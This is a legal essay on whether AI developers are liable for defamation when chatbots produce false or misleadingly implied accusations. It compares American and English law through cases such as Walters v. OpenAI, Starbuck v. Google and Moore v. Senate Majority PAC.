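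*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that Cason's ruling is also good policy because it rewards companies for warning users and working to reduce errors. The ruling also encourages journalists to check what a chatbot tells them, because a newspaper that prints the accusation remains liable for it. That incentive works for a journalist, who has an editor and a legal reason to be careful. The parent choosing a tutor will probably choose someone other than T without checking the accusation, and T, who never saw the warning, loses the work.

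Eugene Volokh had replied to the general argument before the court decided *Walters*. In *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he pointed out that defamation law routinely holds speakers liable for statements they have flagged as possibly wrong. Someone who passes on a rumour is liable even if he calls it a rumour, and under the *Restatement*, someone who repeats a libel is liable even if he expressly says he does not believe it. Publishing an accusation together with the accused person's denial is still libel unless a privilege applies, even though the denial tells readers that the accusation may be false. Volokh argued that the law needs such privileges because a signal of doubt is not a defence.

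The comparison with rumour is weak because a person who hears a rumour supposes that somebody had a reason to start it, while a chatbot's warning, properly understood, means that its answer may have no basis at all. The law professor Orin Kerr suggested that nobody who had tried ChatGPT could think its output factually accurate. If users thought of a chatbot as a random generator of sentences, they would give its accusations less credence than gossip.

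Volokh argued that users do not dismiss chatbot output as unreliable and that the companies do not want them to. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4's results on bar exams and other tests. Its technical report on the model warned that false output can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users learn to trust it on subjects they know and then trust it on others. Volokh's argument seems the stronger one, because a general warning that a chatbot may be wrong is less useful for judging any one answer when errors are rare.

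### The English position

English judges would start from the repetition rule, which applies directly when a chatbot summarises what people have posted about T. A disclaimer that the posts may be mistaken would not help, since Lord Devlin wrote in *Lewis* that a publisher cannot escape by putting "it is rumoured that" in front of a libel. The rule does not strictly apply when the model invents the accusation, since it is not repeating anyone, but it would be strange if a company were better off because its software had made the story up.

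The claimant also does not have to show that anybody believed the words. In *Hough v London Express* (1940), a newspaper mentioned a boxer's "curly-headed wife", but the woman it described was not his wife. His real wife sued. Her witnesses knew that she was married to him and had not been misled. The Court of Appeal still found for her, because it was enough that some people might understand the words in a defamatory sense. Lord Justice Goddard said that words accusing his friend of discreditable conduct defamed the friend to him even if he knew they were untrue. On that reasoning, T could complain about output C even though the neighbour who read it thought the accusation absurd.

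Under English law, Riehl's disbelief would therefore not have defeated the claim when the court decided what the words meant, but it would probably have done so later, because a claimant must also prove serious harm. According to Inforrm, that would be difficult if the words reached only one person, who did not believe them.

English judges read a text as a whole, so a warning on the same screen as a chatbot's output is part of what the reasonable reader sees, as the explanation in *Charleston* was. In *Loutchansky v Times Newspapers* (2001), the Court of Appeal went further and suggested that a newspaper could normally remove the defamatory sting from an article in its online archive by attaching a notice that warned readers not to treat it as true. Developers might rely on this, but the judges had in mind a notice attached to an article that the newspaper knew to be in dispute, so readers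 would know which article to distrust.

A standing notice under a chatbot's text box is the same whether the answer names the capital of France or accuses T. An English judge seems unlikely to let it cure a particular answer, although it might help if the answer itself is worded hesitantly. A sentence in the answer such as "I found no court record that supports this" would have much more effect, unless the rest of the answer outweighed it.

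### When the facts are right and the inference is wrong

The accusations discussed so far are stated in the text, but Output B only implies one: "T left the school in the week that police began investigating abuse there." Suppose a parent reads it above the same disclaimer that Riehl saw, which warned of inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The output contains no inaccurate information, but the parent infers a false connection between the two events.

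Suppose also that the parent checks the output, as OpenAI's terms advised. The school's newsletter gives the date T left, the local newspaper gives the date the investigation began, and both match what the chatbot said. Riehl's checking disproved the accusation against Walters because no such lawsuit existed, but the parent's checking makes the accusation against T more convincing because the chatbot appears to have been right about everything.

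Cason's first ground therefore does not extend easily to defamation by implication. Her reasonable user would not accept the output as fact without verifying it, but verification would confirm what output B states. Her finding on care does not extend easily either, because the efforts OpenAI's expert described were meant to reduce false output. A company could be very good at that without having done anything about misleading arrangements of true facts.

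A developer could still reply that readers suspect T because they assume somebody mentioned the investigation for a reason. That assumption is sound for a newspaper, because a reporter chose to put the two facts together. A user who knows that software assembled the sentence might realise that no one made such a choice, and so draw no conclusion from it. A judge who took the idea of a "reasonable AI user" seriously could accept this argument.

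Chatbots are generally good at picking out what is relevant, and people use them for that reason. Someone who asks about T and receives two facts chosen from many will assume that both bear on T. The usual warnings are about accuracy and do not contradict that assumption. A developer could add a notice that facts mentioned together may be unconnected, but few users would remember it when reading about a teacher and a police investigation. A disclaimer inside the answer ("nothing links T to the investigation") would be clear, but it would also raise the possibility of a link with users who had never thought of one. The simplest fix for output B is to omit the police investigation.

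Warnings work better on some other implications. Output C gives a false address, so a neighbour who distrusts the address has no reason to think about the hostel. The answer that mentions T's charge in 2021 but omits his acquittal in 2022 contains no false statement, but a message that the model's knowledge ends in 2021 would alert the reader that the case may have developed since then, and so warn against the damaging inference. The message would have to appear with the answer, however. Riehl learned of the cutoff from ChatGPT only when he asked a further question.

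### Prompts that ask for the accusation

Riehl kept pressing ChatGPT after getting a response that it could not open the link, and OpenAI described the output in an early motion as one that he had "solicited". This argument is stronger for a developer if the claimant solicited the output.

Robby Starbuck's complaint against Google relied partly on a chatbot's supposed confession that its makers had deliberately biased it against him. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced the confession, but Adams would not assume so before discovery. Google was disputing the confession's value as evidence of malice, but the same objection could apply to the accusations themselves, since a person who coaxes a chatbot into defaming him should not be able to sue over the result.

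In American law, as the *Restatement* sets it out, consent to a publication is a complete defence, and a person who asks for a statement when he has reason to know that it may be defamatory takes that risk. There is an exception for someone who honestly tries to find out what the defamer has been publishing about him. Suppose T hears that a chatbot has been linking him to the police investigation and asks his brother to type "Tell me about T". If output B appears, T has a fair argument that he was only inquiring. The argument is much weaker if his brother types "List the crimes people suspect T of" and repeats it until the chatbot complies.

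In *Duke of Brunswick v Harmer* (1849), the Duke had sent an agent to buy a newspaper some seventeen years old that contained a libel on him. The court treated the sale to the agent as a new publication on which the Duke could sue. In *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), the Court of Appeal doubted that a modern court would allow a claim based on such a sale alone. T's brother would also be a poor witness to serious harm, since he presumably thinks no worse of T than before.

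Consent to one publication does not extend to others. If a stranger had received output B a week earlier, the brother's experiment would not affect T's claim over the stranger's answer. The experiment might help to show what the chatbot tends to write, but it might equally show nothing. The day after Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT, he and Walters each entered Riehl's prompts again, word for word, and neither got the accusation.

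A third party cannot consent on T's behalf, so a stranger's leading question does not give the developer a defence of consent. It can still affect how a reasonable user would take the answer. A user who asks for a short story in which T is a criminal knows that he is reading fiction, though anyone he shows it to may not. But if a user asks "Was T mixed up in the abuse?" and receives output B, the question makes the implied accusation clearer and gives him no reason to doubt it. The developer can argue only that the user already suspected T, which may reduce the harm.

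If the user asks "Who is T?", the developer cannot make even that argument. The user had no suspicion to confirm, T had no part in asking the question, and the warning under the text box is about errors that output B does not contain.

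## Whether the developer must have intended the implied meaning

Nobody at the developer wrote output B, and probably nobody there has heard of T. These facts could decide an American claim, but neither would be a defence to an English libel claim over the accusation readers infer from the sentence.

The leading English case is *Hulton v Jones*. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle* printed a comic sketch of a motor festival at Dieppe, in which a Peckham churchwarden named Artemus Jones enjoyed himself with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said it had invented the character. A barrister of the same name, who was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham, sued, and his friends testified that they had thought the sketch was about him. A jury awarded him £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the verdict. Lord Loreburn said that a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that he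 "intended in his own breast not to defame". It is enough that people who know the circumstances would reasonably think the words defamatory of the claimant. Twenty years later the Court of Appeal applied the same principle to an implied meaning in Mrs Cassidy's case.

Parliament has softened this rule but has not abolished it. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a publisher can offer a correction, an apology and compensation. If the claimant refuses, the offer is a defence, unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the words referred to the claimant and were both false and defamatory of him. A publisher that relies on the offer gives up its other defences. Such an offer would suit a developer sued over output C, because the developer had no reason to associate an address in Mill Lane with sex offenders.

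### Fault in American law

American states applied much the same strict rule until *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Supporters of Martin Luther King had paid for a full-page advertisement about the treatment of civil-rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama, and some of its details were wrong. The advertisement did not name L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, but he argued that readers would blame him for the police conduct it described. An Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that free debate inevitably contains errors and that people who must guarantee every statement about an official will say less. It required officials to prove actual malice with "convincing clarity", and soon extended the rule to other public figures.

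Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and does not require ill will. Reckless disregard means that the publisher seriously doubted the statement, so a careless publisher who had no doubts is not liable. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's own files held news stories that contradicted the advertisement. The Court held that this did not prove knowledge, because the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. Failing to check the files was negligence at most. Similarly, a developer's training data might include a report that clears T without any employee knowing it.

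The Court set a lower bar for private people in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). A magazine published by the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a Leninist and claimed that his police file took "a big, Irish cop to lift". Gertz had no criminal record. The Court held that states could choose their own standard for private claimants as long as they did not impose liability without fault.

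The Court limited that holding to statements whose danger to reputation is apparent. It said that different considerations would apply to a misstatement that "did not warn a reasonably prudent editor or broadcaster of its defamatory potential", and it has never settled what they are. Output B contains a warning, since it puts a named teacher in the same sentence as a police investigation into abuse. Output C is only an address, so its developer could argue that carelessness about an address is not enough fault for a libel judgment, and that the Constitution requires something closer to knowledge of the hostel. T could reply that the limit only requires the developer to have also been careless about the defamatory meaning.

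Section 580B of the *Restatement* supports T's reading. It makes a publisher liable to a private person if the publisher knows that the statement is false and defames him, recklessly disregards these matters, or negligently fails to find them out. T would therefore have to prove that the developer was careless about whether he had lived in Mill Lane and about whether saying so would harm him. The second would be very hard to prove unless the model's input mentioned the hostel, for example in notes from an earlier conversation. T could then compare the notes to the newspaper's files in *Sullivan*, since a private claimant has to prove only negligence.

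### The intended-implication rule

A defendant can know that an accusation is false without realising that her words imply it. A reporter who writes that T went to prison, knowing that he did not, must also know that the sentence defames him. But a reporter who writes output B, knowing that T had nothing to do with the abuse, may have meant only to say when he left. American courts have therefore also required that the defendant intended, endorsed or recklessly disregarded the implied meaning.

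Courts have addressed intent in two ways, one of which looks at what the words suggest about their author. *White v. Fraternal Order of Police* (1990) concerned reports of irregularities in a Washington, D.C., police officer's drug tests. The federal appeals court there held that true facts are not libellous merely because a reader could draw a defamatory inference from them. The manner or language of the report must also suggest that the defendant "intends or endorses" the inference. The court added that whether the defendant actually intended or endorsed it does not matter in deciding what the words mean. *Chapin*, the case about the charity's gift packages, took its test from *White*.

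That version can apply to a chatbot, because wording can suggest that an author endorses an accusation even when there is no author. "T left abruptly as police closed in on abusers at the school" would probably meet the test whether a reporter or a model produced it. The neutral wording of output B probably would not.

Other courts ask, as part of actual malice, whether someone actually intended the implied meaning. In 1980 NBC reported on the singer Wayne Newton's purchase of a Las Vegas hotel and his contacts with a man linked to organised crime. Newton said the broadcast implied that the Mafia had helped him buy the hotel, and a jury awarded him more than $19 million. The federal appeals court for the western states overturned the judgment in *Newton v. NBC* (1990). It held that even if the impression was "clear and unescapable" (quoted in *Moore v. Cecil*, on FindLaw), this did not prove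 that NBC had meant to give it. The same court applied the rule in *Dodds v. ABC* (1998), ruling against a California judge who complained that a television report implied he decided cases with a crystal ball.

*Kendall v. Daily News* (2013), in which a US Virgin Islands judge sued a local newspaper, gave the fullest explanation of why intent needs separate proof. Ordinarily, proof that a publisher knew a statement was false also proves an intention to defame. That inference fails when a statement has both an innocent and a defamatory meaning, because the publisher may have intended only the innocent one. The claimant must therefore produce other evidence that the publisher intended the defamatory meaning or knew that it was likely.

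### Moore v. Cecil

Roy Moore, a former chief justice of Alabama, was the Republican candidate in a 2017 special election for the US Senate. Late in the campaign, news outlets reported that several women had accused him of sexual misconduct or of pursuing them when they were teenagers and he was in his thirties. He denied wrongdoing. Senate Majority PAC, a group supporting his opponent, based a television advertisement on the reports and ran it about 533 times between 27 November and 6 December.

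The advertisement had six frames, each with text that a narrator read aloud. The second quoted a website's claim that a shopping mall had banned Moore for "soliciting sex from young girls". The third read, "One he approached 'was 14 and working as Santa's helper'", quoting the news site AL.com. Both frames cited their sources.

The Santa's helper was Wendy Miller, who had said that Moore told her she looked pretty when she was 14 and asked her out when she was 16. Nobody had reported that he asked her for sex, and she testified that he never did. The trial judge held that the second frame alone could not support a claim because earlier reports supported it. The case went to the jury on what the two frames implied together, that Moore had solicited a 14-year-old for sex. In August 2022 the jury awarded him $8.2 million.

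A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, reversed that judgment on 24 April 2026 and ordered the trial court to enter judgment for the group. Judge Elizabeth Branch, writing for all three judges, adopted the reasoning in *Kendall*. A public figure who sues over an implication must prove two things by clear and convincing evidence:

1. The defendant knew that the implied statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
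2. The defendant intended to convey the implied meaning or recklessly disregarded it, which means knowing that the meaning was "not just possible, but likely" and publishing anyway.

Branch decided the appeal on the second requirement alone. Moore had offered three proofs of intention, and she rejected each.

Moore relied first on the jury's disbelief of the group's witnesses. Its president, its research director and a spokesman had testified that the two frames made separate points and that they had not meant to combine them. Branch accepted that the jury must have disbelieved them. But under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), disbelief of a denial is not evidence that the opposite is true, so Moore needed other evidence.

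He then argued that the advertisement itself proved its makers' intent, because "one he approached" had to refer to the young girls in the previous frame, which made the implication the most obvious message. Branch agreed that viewers could take the frames that way. But actual malice depends on what the makers had in mind, and inferring it from the viewers' impression would make publishers liable for implications they had conveyed only through negligence. She distinguished *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), in which a writer had allegedly altered a man's quotations, because the advertisement's quotations were accurate. Its citations also counted in the group's favour, because viewers could look up the articles. In a footnote she allowed that some other publication might prove its author's intention by itself, but she gave no example.

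Finally, Moore argued that the group's researchers must have known that no source said he had solicited Miller, because they had compared the script with its sources line by line. Branch thought the fact-checking suggested instead that the researchers never noticed the implication, since they had checked every stated fact but not what the script implied. At most, she wrote, the group had been negligent in making "a poor choice of words" in the third frame.

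Moore's lawyer Jeffrey Wittenbrink asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, No. 26-122, argued that a plaintiff should not have to prove separately that a publisher intended the implication if it deliberately assembled accurate excerpts into a false message. He noted that the jury had already found that intention, under an instruction the group itself had requested. Alternatively, he asked the Court to reconsider *Sullivan*. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Moore v. Senate Majority PAC* (2026) shows that Justice Thomas, a persistent critic of *Sullivan*, refused in June to suspend the Eleventh Circuit's ruling. On 5 October the Court declined to hear the appeal, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Supreme Court rejects Roy Moore's push to restore $8.2M defamation verdict*. The refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not mean that the justices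 agreed with it.

Wittenbrink's point about the instruction is weaker than it looks. The instruction let the jury find for Moore if the group had recklessly disregarded "the possibility" that an average viewer would see the implication, and Branch's test requires more than a possibility. His broader complaint is harder to answer. People who insinuate on purpose rarely put it in writing. If a jury can infer nothing from the text, the checking or the witnesses' unconvincing denials, a claimant may need a confession or a damaging email. Branch answers that the alternative would punish campaigners and reporters for failing to notice a second meaning, and the Court designed *Sullivan* to protect honest mistakes about politicians.

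If T were a politician, his claim over output B would be very weak under *Moore*. Engineers who said they never thought about T would be telling the truth, so there would be no testimony to disbelieve. The neutral sentence is weaker evidence of intent than the third frame was. The developer's accuracy tests would count in its favour, as the group's fact-checking did, and so would links to the pages that give the two dates.

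The rule fits a chatbot awkwardly, however. *Kendall* required separate proof because a writer may have had the innocent meaning in mind, but nobody had any meaning in mind when the model generated output B. T could therefore argue that the reason for the rule does not apply. The developer could reply that a company that never thought about T is even further from actual malice than a reporter who misjudged a sentence. The reply seems stronger under current law, since the claimant must prove a guilty state of mind.

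### Whose intention could count

One could say that a model "intends" an implication in a loose sense, for instance if it tends to choose facts that make an answer more striking. That would not help a claimant, because no American court has treated a model's internal processing as a state of mind in a libel case, and under *Sullivan* the relevant state of mind is that of people in the defendant's organisation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Judge Cason therefore asked what someone at the company could have known.

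The people who design and tune the model are better candidates for having the required state of mind. Suppose that a deployer instructs it to "mention any scandal connected with the person's workplace", because that keeps users reading. The employee who wrote the instruction must have foreseen that some answers would link innocent people to crimes. But she had never heard of T and did not know whether he had done anything wrong. Her general awareness that the product sometimes makes false insinuations is probably not actual malice with respect to T, just as OpenAI's general awareness that ChatGPT invented facts was not enough in *Walters*. It would be different if she had singled T out, or had seen test answers about him and approved them.

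Another possible source of evidence is the working notes that some models generate before they answer. The notes before output B might read, "The dates coincide, so the user may want to know about the investigation." A reporter's note to that effect would be the evidence that Moore lacked, but a log that no employee has read does not show anyone's intention, and such notes do not always reflect what determined the answer. They could still help a private claimant prove negligence by showing that the design let the software combine two unrelated facts for a reason the developer could have detected.

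Employees who learn about an output after the chatbot produces it are the people most likely to have the necessary state of mind. A newspaper usually prints an article once, so a complaint the next day comes too late to prove what its editors knew when they published it. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's refusal to retract did not prove actual malice. A chatbot, however, can repeat the same accusation, and each new answer is a separate communication to a user. If an employee reads T's letter on Monday and another user receives the accusation on Tuesday, the employee knew about the problem before the second answer.

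### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google, separate from the one he settled with Meta, has tested this theory further than any other American case. In her opinion of 24 July 2026, Adams set out the allegations, which she had to assume were true at that stage.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if a user asked it to. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him that day, and they corresponded by email. After he complained again in February 2024, a senior director at Google began following his account. Two days later the employee told him that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini.

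Starbuck's lawsuit does not concern those early answers. He sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and he sued over 22 outputs that he dates between 14 August and 17 October. According to the complaint, they included these claims:

- At least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, harassment or assault, and someone had accused him of raping a minor.
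- He had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, a claim that appears four times in the list.
- He had a conviction for breaching a restraining order, and a "confirmed criminal record" made him an unacceptable risk to children.
- He had abused an ex-wife, who does not exist.
- He had lied about serving in the military.
- He had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment.

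Starbuck says that all the statements are fabricated and that Google's software invented sources for them. Google did not argue that any were true. It assumed for its motion that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question.

Starbuck's most unusual evidence came from the chatbot. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disagreed with, and said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google answered that a plaintiff who calls a chatbot a habitual liar cannot ask a judge to believe its confession. This is a good objection, because a model produces statements about its own design in the same way as its other answers, and nothing in the complaint suggests that this one had access to its designers' intentions. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) singles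 out this theory of actual malice as "sensational," a word that Adams had also used.

Adams let the claim proceed because it was still at the pleading stage. A complaint survives in Delaware's courts if success is reasonably conceivable, which she treated as a matter of possibility. Federal courts require plausibility, a higher standard. Starbuck needs only to allege malice in general terms for now, although he must eventually prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Adams found it possible that the confession was accurate. She also found it possible that the two letters, which she had not seen, listed the false statements and reached the people who control Google's outputs, and that those people did nothing. Google said the legal department was the wrong recipient, but Adams would not assume that the department had no role in policing the outputs, since running such a product is a team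 effort.

The ruling therefore does not establish that a letter to a legal department proves actual malice. Starbuck must still show that the responsible individuals had the necessary state of mind. In *Can AI Libel You?*, a recorded discussion, law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) cover Delaware's unusually permissive pleading rules, among other features of the case. A federal judge might have asked Starbuck for more detail about the letters.

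The case is a limited guide to implied accusations because almost all of the 22 outputs make their accusations expressly. Even "women have accused him of assault", which leaves the reader to infer guilt, is false on its face if no woman has accused him. Google's staff could have checked each claim against court records or the news. If the letters listed the statements, anyone who read them would have known what to look for. A letter from T, however, would have to explain that two true dates, placed together, imply an accusation against him.

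### Notice, design and unavoidable errors

*Large Libel Models?* (2023), Eugene Volokh's article on liability for AI output, proposed the approach that Starbuck's letters follow. If a company learns that its model is producing a specific false accusation about a specific person and does nothing, later outputs can meet the actual malice standard. The proposal fits *Sullivan* well because it requires people at the company to actually know about the false accusation. It also protects developers from liability to public figures for errors they don't know about. James Keene's amended complaint against Google also depends partly on notice. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that false AI Overviews continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told the company they were wrong.

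For an implied accusation, notice can also supply the evidence of intention that *Moore* requires. Staff learn from the letter what readers infer and that the inference is false. If T encloses messages from two parents who cancelled lessons after reading output B, the developer can hardly claim that it thought the second meaning unlikely.

The first difficulty is that people often write to publishers to deny true accusations, and American courts do not treat a bare denial as proof that a publisher knew it was wrong, so T should send evidence, such as a resignation letter dated months before the investigation. The second is that a teacher whom police really did investigate could send the same kind of letter, and a developer that wants to avoid trouble may delete accurate information about him. Staff can look up whether someone was convicted, but they have to use judgment to decide whether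 a sentence insinuates something.

Notice also comes too late to help the first people who lose work or friends. Nina Brown, in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), recommends treating chatbot defamation as a product liability problem. The claimant would show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable, safer design, and would not have to prove anyone's state of mind about a particular answer. For output B, a safer design might let the model mention a crime beside a person's name only if a source connects the two. Volokh would also let private claimants sue for negligent design if they prove actual losses, and he suggests checking whether the quotations in an output exist. That check would catch an invented newspaper article but not output B, which quotes nobody.

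Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) focuses on an earlier question, whether the developer owes a duty of care at all. Courts have been slow to hold people liable for giving careless information, partly to protect free speech. Libel is the main exception, so T has an easier task than someone suing over a chatbot's bad advice. But Bambauer's concern about free speech still applies to the remedy. A rule against mentioning crimes near names would make answers to "What happened at the school in 2019?" less useful, because a parent who asks may want to know both that staff left and that police arrived.

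In *Inevitable Errors* (2025), Lyrissa Lidsky and Andrew Daves discuss models that work through a problem in steps before answering. As their title indicates, some false output will remain however carefully a company builds such a model. If so, a false answer cannot by itself prove negligence, and a claimant must identify something the developer should have done differently. A developer may still be at fault for some errors, because even if it cannot eliminate insinuations, it may be able to measure them by surveying readers and reduce the most common kinds.

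However, developers have an incentive not to test. Records showing that 5% of answers about teachers wrongly implied that the teacher had committed a crime would help a claimant prove that the developer knew of the risk, while a developer that never tested would have no such records to disclose. For public figures, the records would probably not matter much, because they are not about the individual claimant. For private people, a court could remove the incentive by treating the failure to test as evidence of negligence. This seems to be the best use of the design approach, because it gives developers a reason to look for false implications as well as false statements.

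### Output B before and after a complaint

Suppose a user receives output B on 1 March. On 10 March T writes to the developer, enclosing a resignation letter, which predates the investigation, and a message from a parent who took the output as an accusation. An employee responsible for the model's answers reads everything and takes no action. On 1 April another user asks about T and receives the same sentence.

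If T is a candidate for Congress, his claim over the March answer fails in a court that follows *Moore*, because nobody at the developer knew that anything about him was false or that any implication existed. His claim over the April answer is much stronger. The employee knew that the implied accusation was false and that at least one person had read the answer that way, and could expect others to do the same. The developer could argue that the employee honestly disagreed with the parent's reading. Under *Moore*, that argument is hard to defeat just by disbelieving the employee, so T would want the employee's emails as evidence.

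T is a teacher and a private figure, so under the ordinary negligence standard he does not have to prove that anyone intended the implied meaning. To recover for the March answer, he would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested for such implications or designed the model differently. He would need expert evidence on that point, and the plaintiff in Walters lost partly because he had none. For the April answer, he would not have to show that the design was at fault, because ignoring a documented complaint is careless by any standard. Ignoring the complaint might also amount to actual malice, which would let him seek presumed and punitive damages.

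But in a court that follows *Chapin* or *White*, T must still show that the sentence itself suggests endorsement of the accusation. The letter did not make the sentence any less neutral, so he could lose there even with perfect proof of what the employee knew.

| T's position | Answer of 1 March | Answer of 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Public figure, under *Moore* | Fails: no knowledge or intention | Arguable, if T can prove what the employee understood |
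| Private teacher, negligence only | Possible, with expert evidence of careless design or testing | Strong on fault |
| Either, where the court also follows *Chapin* | Probably fails on the wording | Probably still fails on the wording |
| England | No fault needed | No fault needed, and an offer of amends is no longer a safe defence |

A developer might also change the wording without removing the accusation. If the April answer reads "T's departure coincided with the start of a police investigation into abuse", T's letter had already given the company notice of the problem, even if nobody had complained about that particular sentence. In the American cases, the relevant state of mind concerns the defamatory meaning, so notice of one version should count against the developer for any other that plainly conveys the same thing. The argument weakens as the outputs diverge. If the April answer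 falsely says that T once lived in Mill Lane, a letter about the police investigation would not have given the company notice that the address implied an accusation.

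## Whether the developer counts as the publisher

T can sue the developer over output B only if the developer published it. Newspapers rarely dispute that they published a statement, but a developer can argue that a private answer to one user is not a publication, or that the real publisher is somebody else, such as the company that offers the chatbot, the user who asked the question or the websites that supplied the facts.

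### One answer to one user

A chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen, and libel law requires only one reader other than the person defamed. Volokh, in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, points out that libel and slander have always covered communications between two people, such as a personal letter, a telephone call or a note about a former employee's work. The *Restatement* defines publication as communication "intentionally or by a negligent act to one other than the person defamed".

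American law requires a larger audience for some related claims. Someone who sues over the disclosure of private facts must show "publicity", meaning that the facts reached the public at large or so many people that they were almost certain to become public knowledge. Volokh thinks a chatbot could meet even that test if it gave many users much the same answer at different times, because a website also reaches its readers one by one.

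The phrase "intentionally or by a negligent act" concerns the act of communicating, not what the speaker knew about the accusation. If a man keeps a libellous note in his desk and a stranger unexpectedly reads it, he has not published it. A developer cannot make the same argument about output B, because it built the service to deliver answers to users.

English courts also treat communication to a small audience as publication. In *Pullman v Hill* (1891), the Court of Appeal held that a firm had published a libellous letter by dictating it to a clerk.

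OpenAI made a different argument in an early motion in *Walters*. It described ChatGPT as a tool that helps users draft text and noted that, under its terms, the user owns the output. On this view, the output is more like the user's own writing. But a ghostwriter who sends a client a draft has communicated it to the client, whoever owns the copyright, and Riehl learned of the supposed embezzlement from ChatGPT.

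Proving that someone received an output is harder than establishing that one recipient is enough. American courts presume that somebody read a newspaper with a general circulation, but a chatbot may have shown the accusation only to the claimant. Google argued that Robby Starbuck had not identified who received the 22 outputs. According to the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google* (2026), he alleged that his children and colleagues had received them. He also said that a woman had asked him about assault allegations she saw in a Google AI tool, and that another person had come to believe he took part in the Capitol riot. Judge Adams held that he did not have to name them at that stage, but his lawyer conceded that identifying the two strangers could become a problem. Bot Mutiny reports that James Keene's amended complaint against Google does name people who, he says, saw the same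 or similar results.

### Developer, deployer and user

At common law, the reporter, editor, newspaper owner and printer could all be liable as publishers of the same libelous article, so a developer does not escape liability simply because someone else was also involved.

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, so it is both developer and deployer. Suppose instead that a tutoring agency puts a chatbot on its website and pays a developer to run the model behind it. A parent asks about T, and output B appears under the agency's name. The agency decided to offer the chatbot, wrote its standing instructions and displayed the answer, much as a newspaper displays a story. The developer resembles a news agency that supplied the story, and a claimant can sue a news agency as well as the newspapers that print its reports.

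Many American courts excuse a newspaper that reprints a reputable news agency's report without any reason to doubt it. The tutoring agency might claim the same protection, but the comparison is weak because the developer's terms probably warn that the model makes mistakes, and a news agency gives no such warning about its reports.

A user who reads an answer alone only receives a publication. Unless an employee later reads the log, typing "Did T abuse those children?" probably publishes nothing either, since the question goes to a computer. A user who passes the answer on to someone else does publish it. The Dallas Bar Association's *Headnotes* (2026) predicts that some claimants will sue the person who wrote the prompt or republished the output, and observes that republication cases "fit more naturally into traditional defamation doctrines". In England, the repetition rule would prevent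 a parent who forwards "T abused pupils" to other parents from relying on the fact that a chatbot wrote it.

Someone who coaxes a chatbot into accusing T so he can circulate a screenshot is surely the main wrongdoer. The developer might still have published the accusation to that user, but this would matter little because the user knew how he had obtained it.

### Models that other people run

Developers also release models for others to run. Google's Gemma models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights, the numbers that training produced, and run the models on their own computers. In autumn 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of rape against her. Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for software developers, and said it had not intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions.

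When a user ran Gemma in AI Studio, Google's computers generated the answer and sent it to the user, so Google's role was much the same as with any other chatbot. But if the tutoring agency downloads Gemma and runs it on its own server, Google does not see the question or the answer and cannot withdraw the answer. The agency is clearly a publisher in that case, and T would struggle to show that Google is one too.

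T could argue that Google participated in the publication by supplying the model that generated the words. Unlike a maker of printing presses, Google influences the content, because its training decisions affect what every copy of Gemma writes. But the weights do not contain output B as a book contains a sentence, since the output also depends on the user's question, the agency's instructions and any further training by the agency. Libel law has usually required some part in communicating particular words, and releasing weights seems too remote from that. A claim for negligent design, which Nina Brown recommends for chatbots generally, would suit this situation better than a libel claim.

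Adams's opinion does not address this problem. It mentions Gemma only as one of the tools in Starbuck's complaint and groups all the products under the label "Google AI". If any of the 22 outputs came from a copy of Gemma that someone else was running, Google would have a much better argument on publication than the one it made.

### Passive intermediaries in English law

English judges have refused to treat some internet companies as publishers because they only carried or located other people's words. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), a man sued three internet service providers over libels that people had posted about him using the providers' connections. Mr Justice Eady dismissed the claims against the providers. He held that a publisher must have "knowing involvement in the process of publication of the relevant words" and compared the providers to the postal service, which does not publish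 the letters it delivers.

Eady extended this reasoning to search results in *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009). Contributors to an online forum had called a company's distance-learning courses a scam, and Google's results displayed extracts from their posts. Eady held that Google had not published the extracts, because its software had selected them without human involvement in response to a user's search terms. Even after the company complained, Google could not easily stop the same words from appearing in another search.

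*Tamiz v Google* concerned comments on a blog that Google hosted. Eady J compared Google to the owner of a wall that somebody had covered in graffiti. The Court of Appeal (2013) disagreed in part. It thought Google might have become a publisher if it left the comments up too long after a complaint. It relied on a 1937 case in which a golf club had left a mocking verse on its wall. The claim still failed because hardly anyone would have read the comments in the short time between the complaint and their removal.

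These cases give a developer considerable support for arguing that it did not publish output B. No employee was knowingly involved in publishing the output, if "the relevant words" means that exact sentence. Software generated it in response to a user's question, as in the case about the courses, and the developer cannot easily guarantee that the same implication will not recur.

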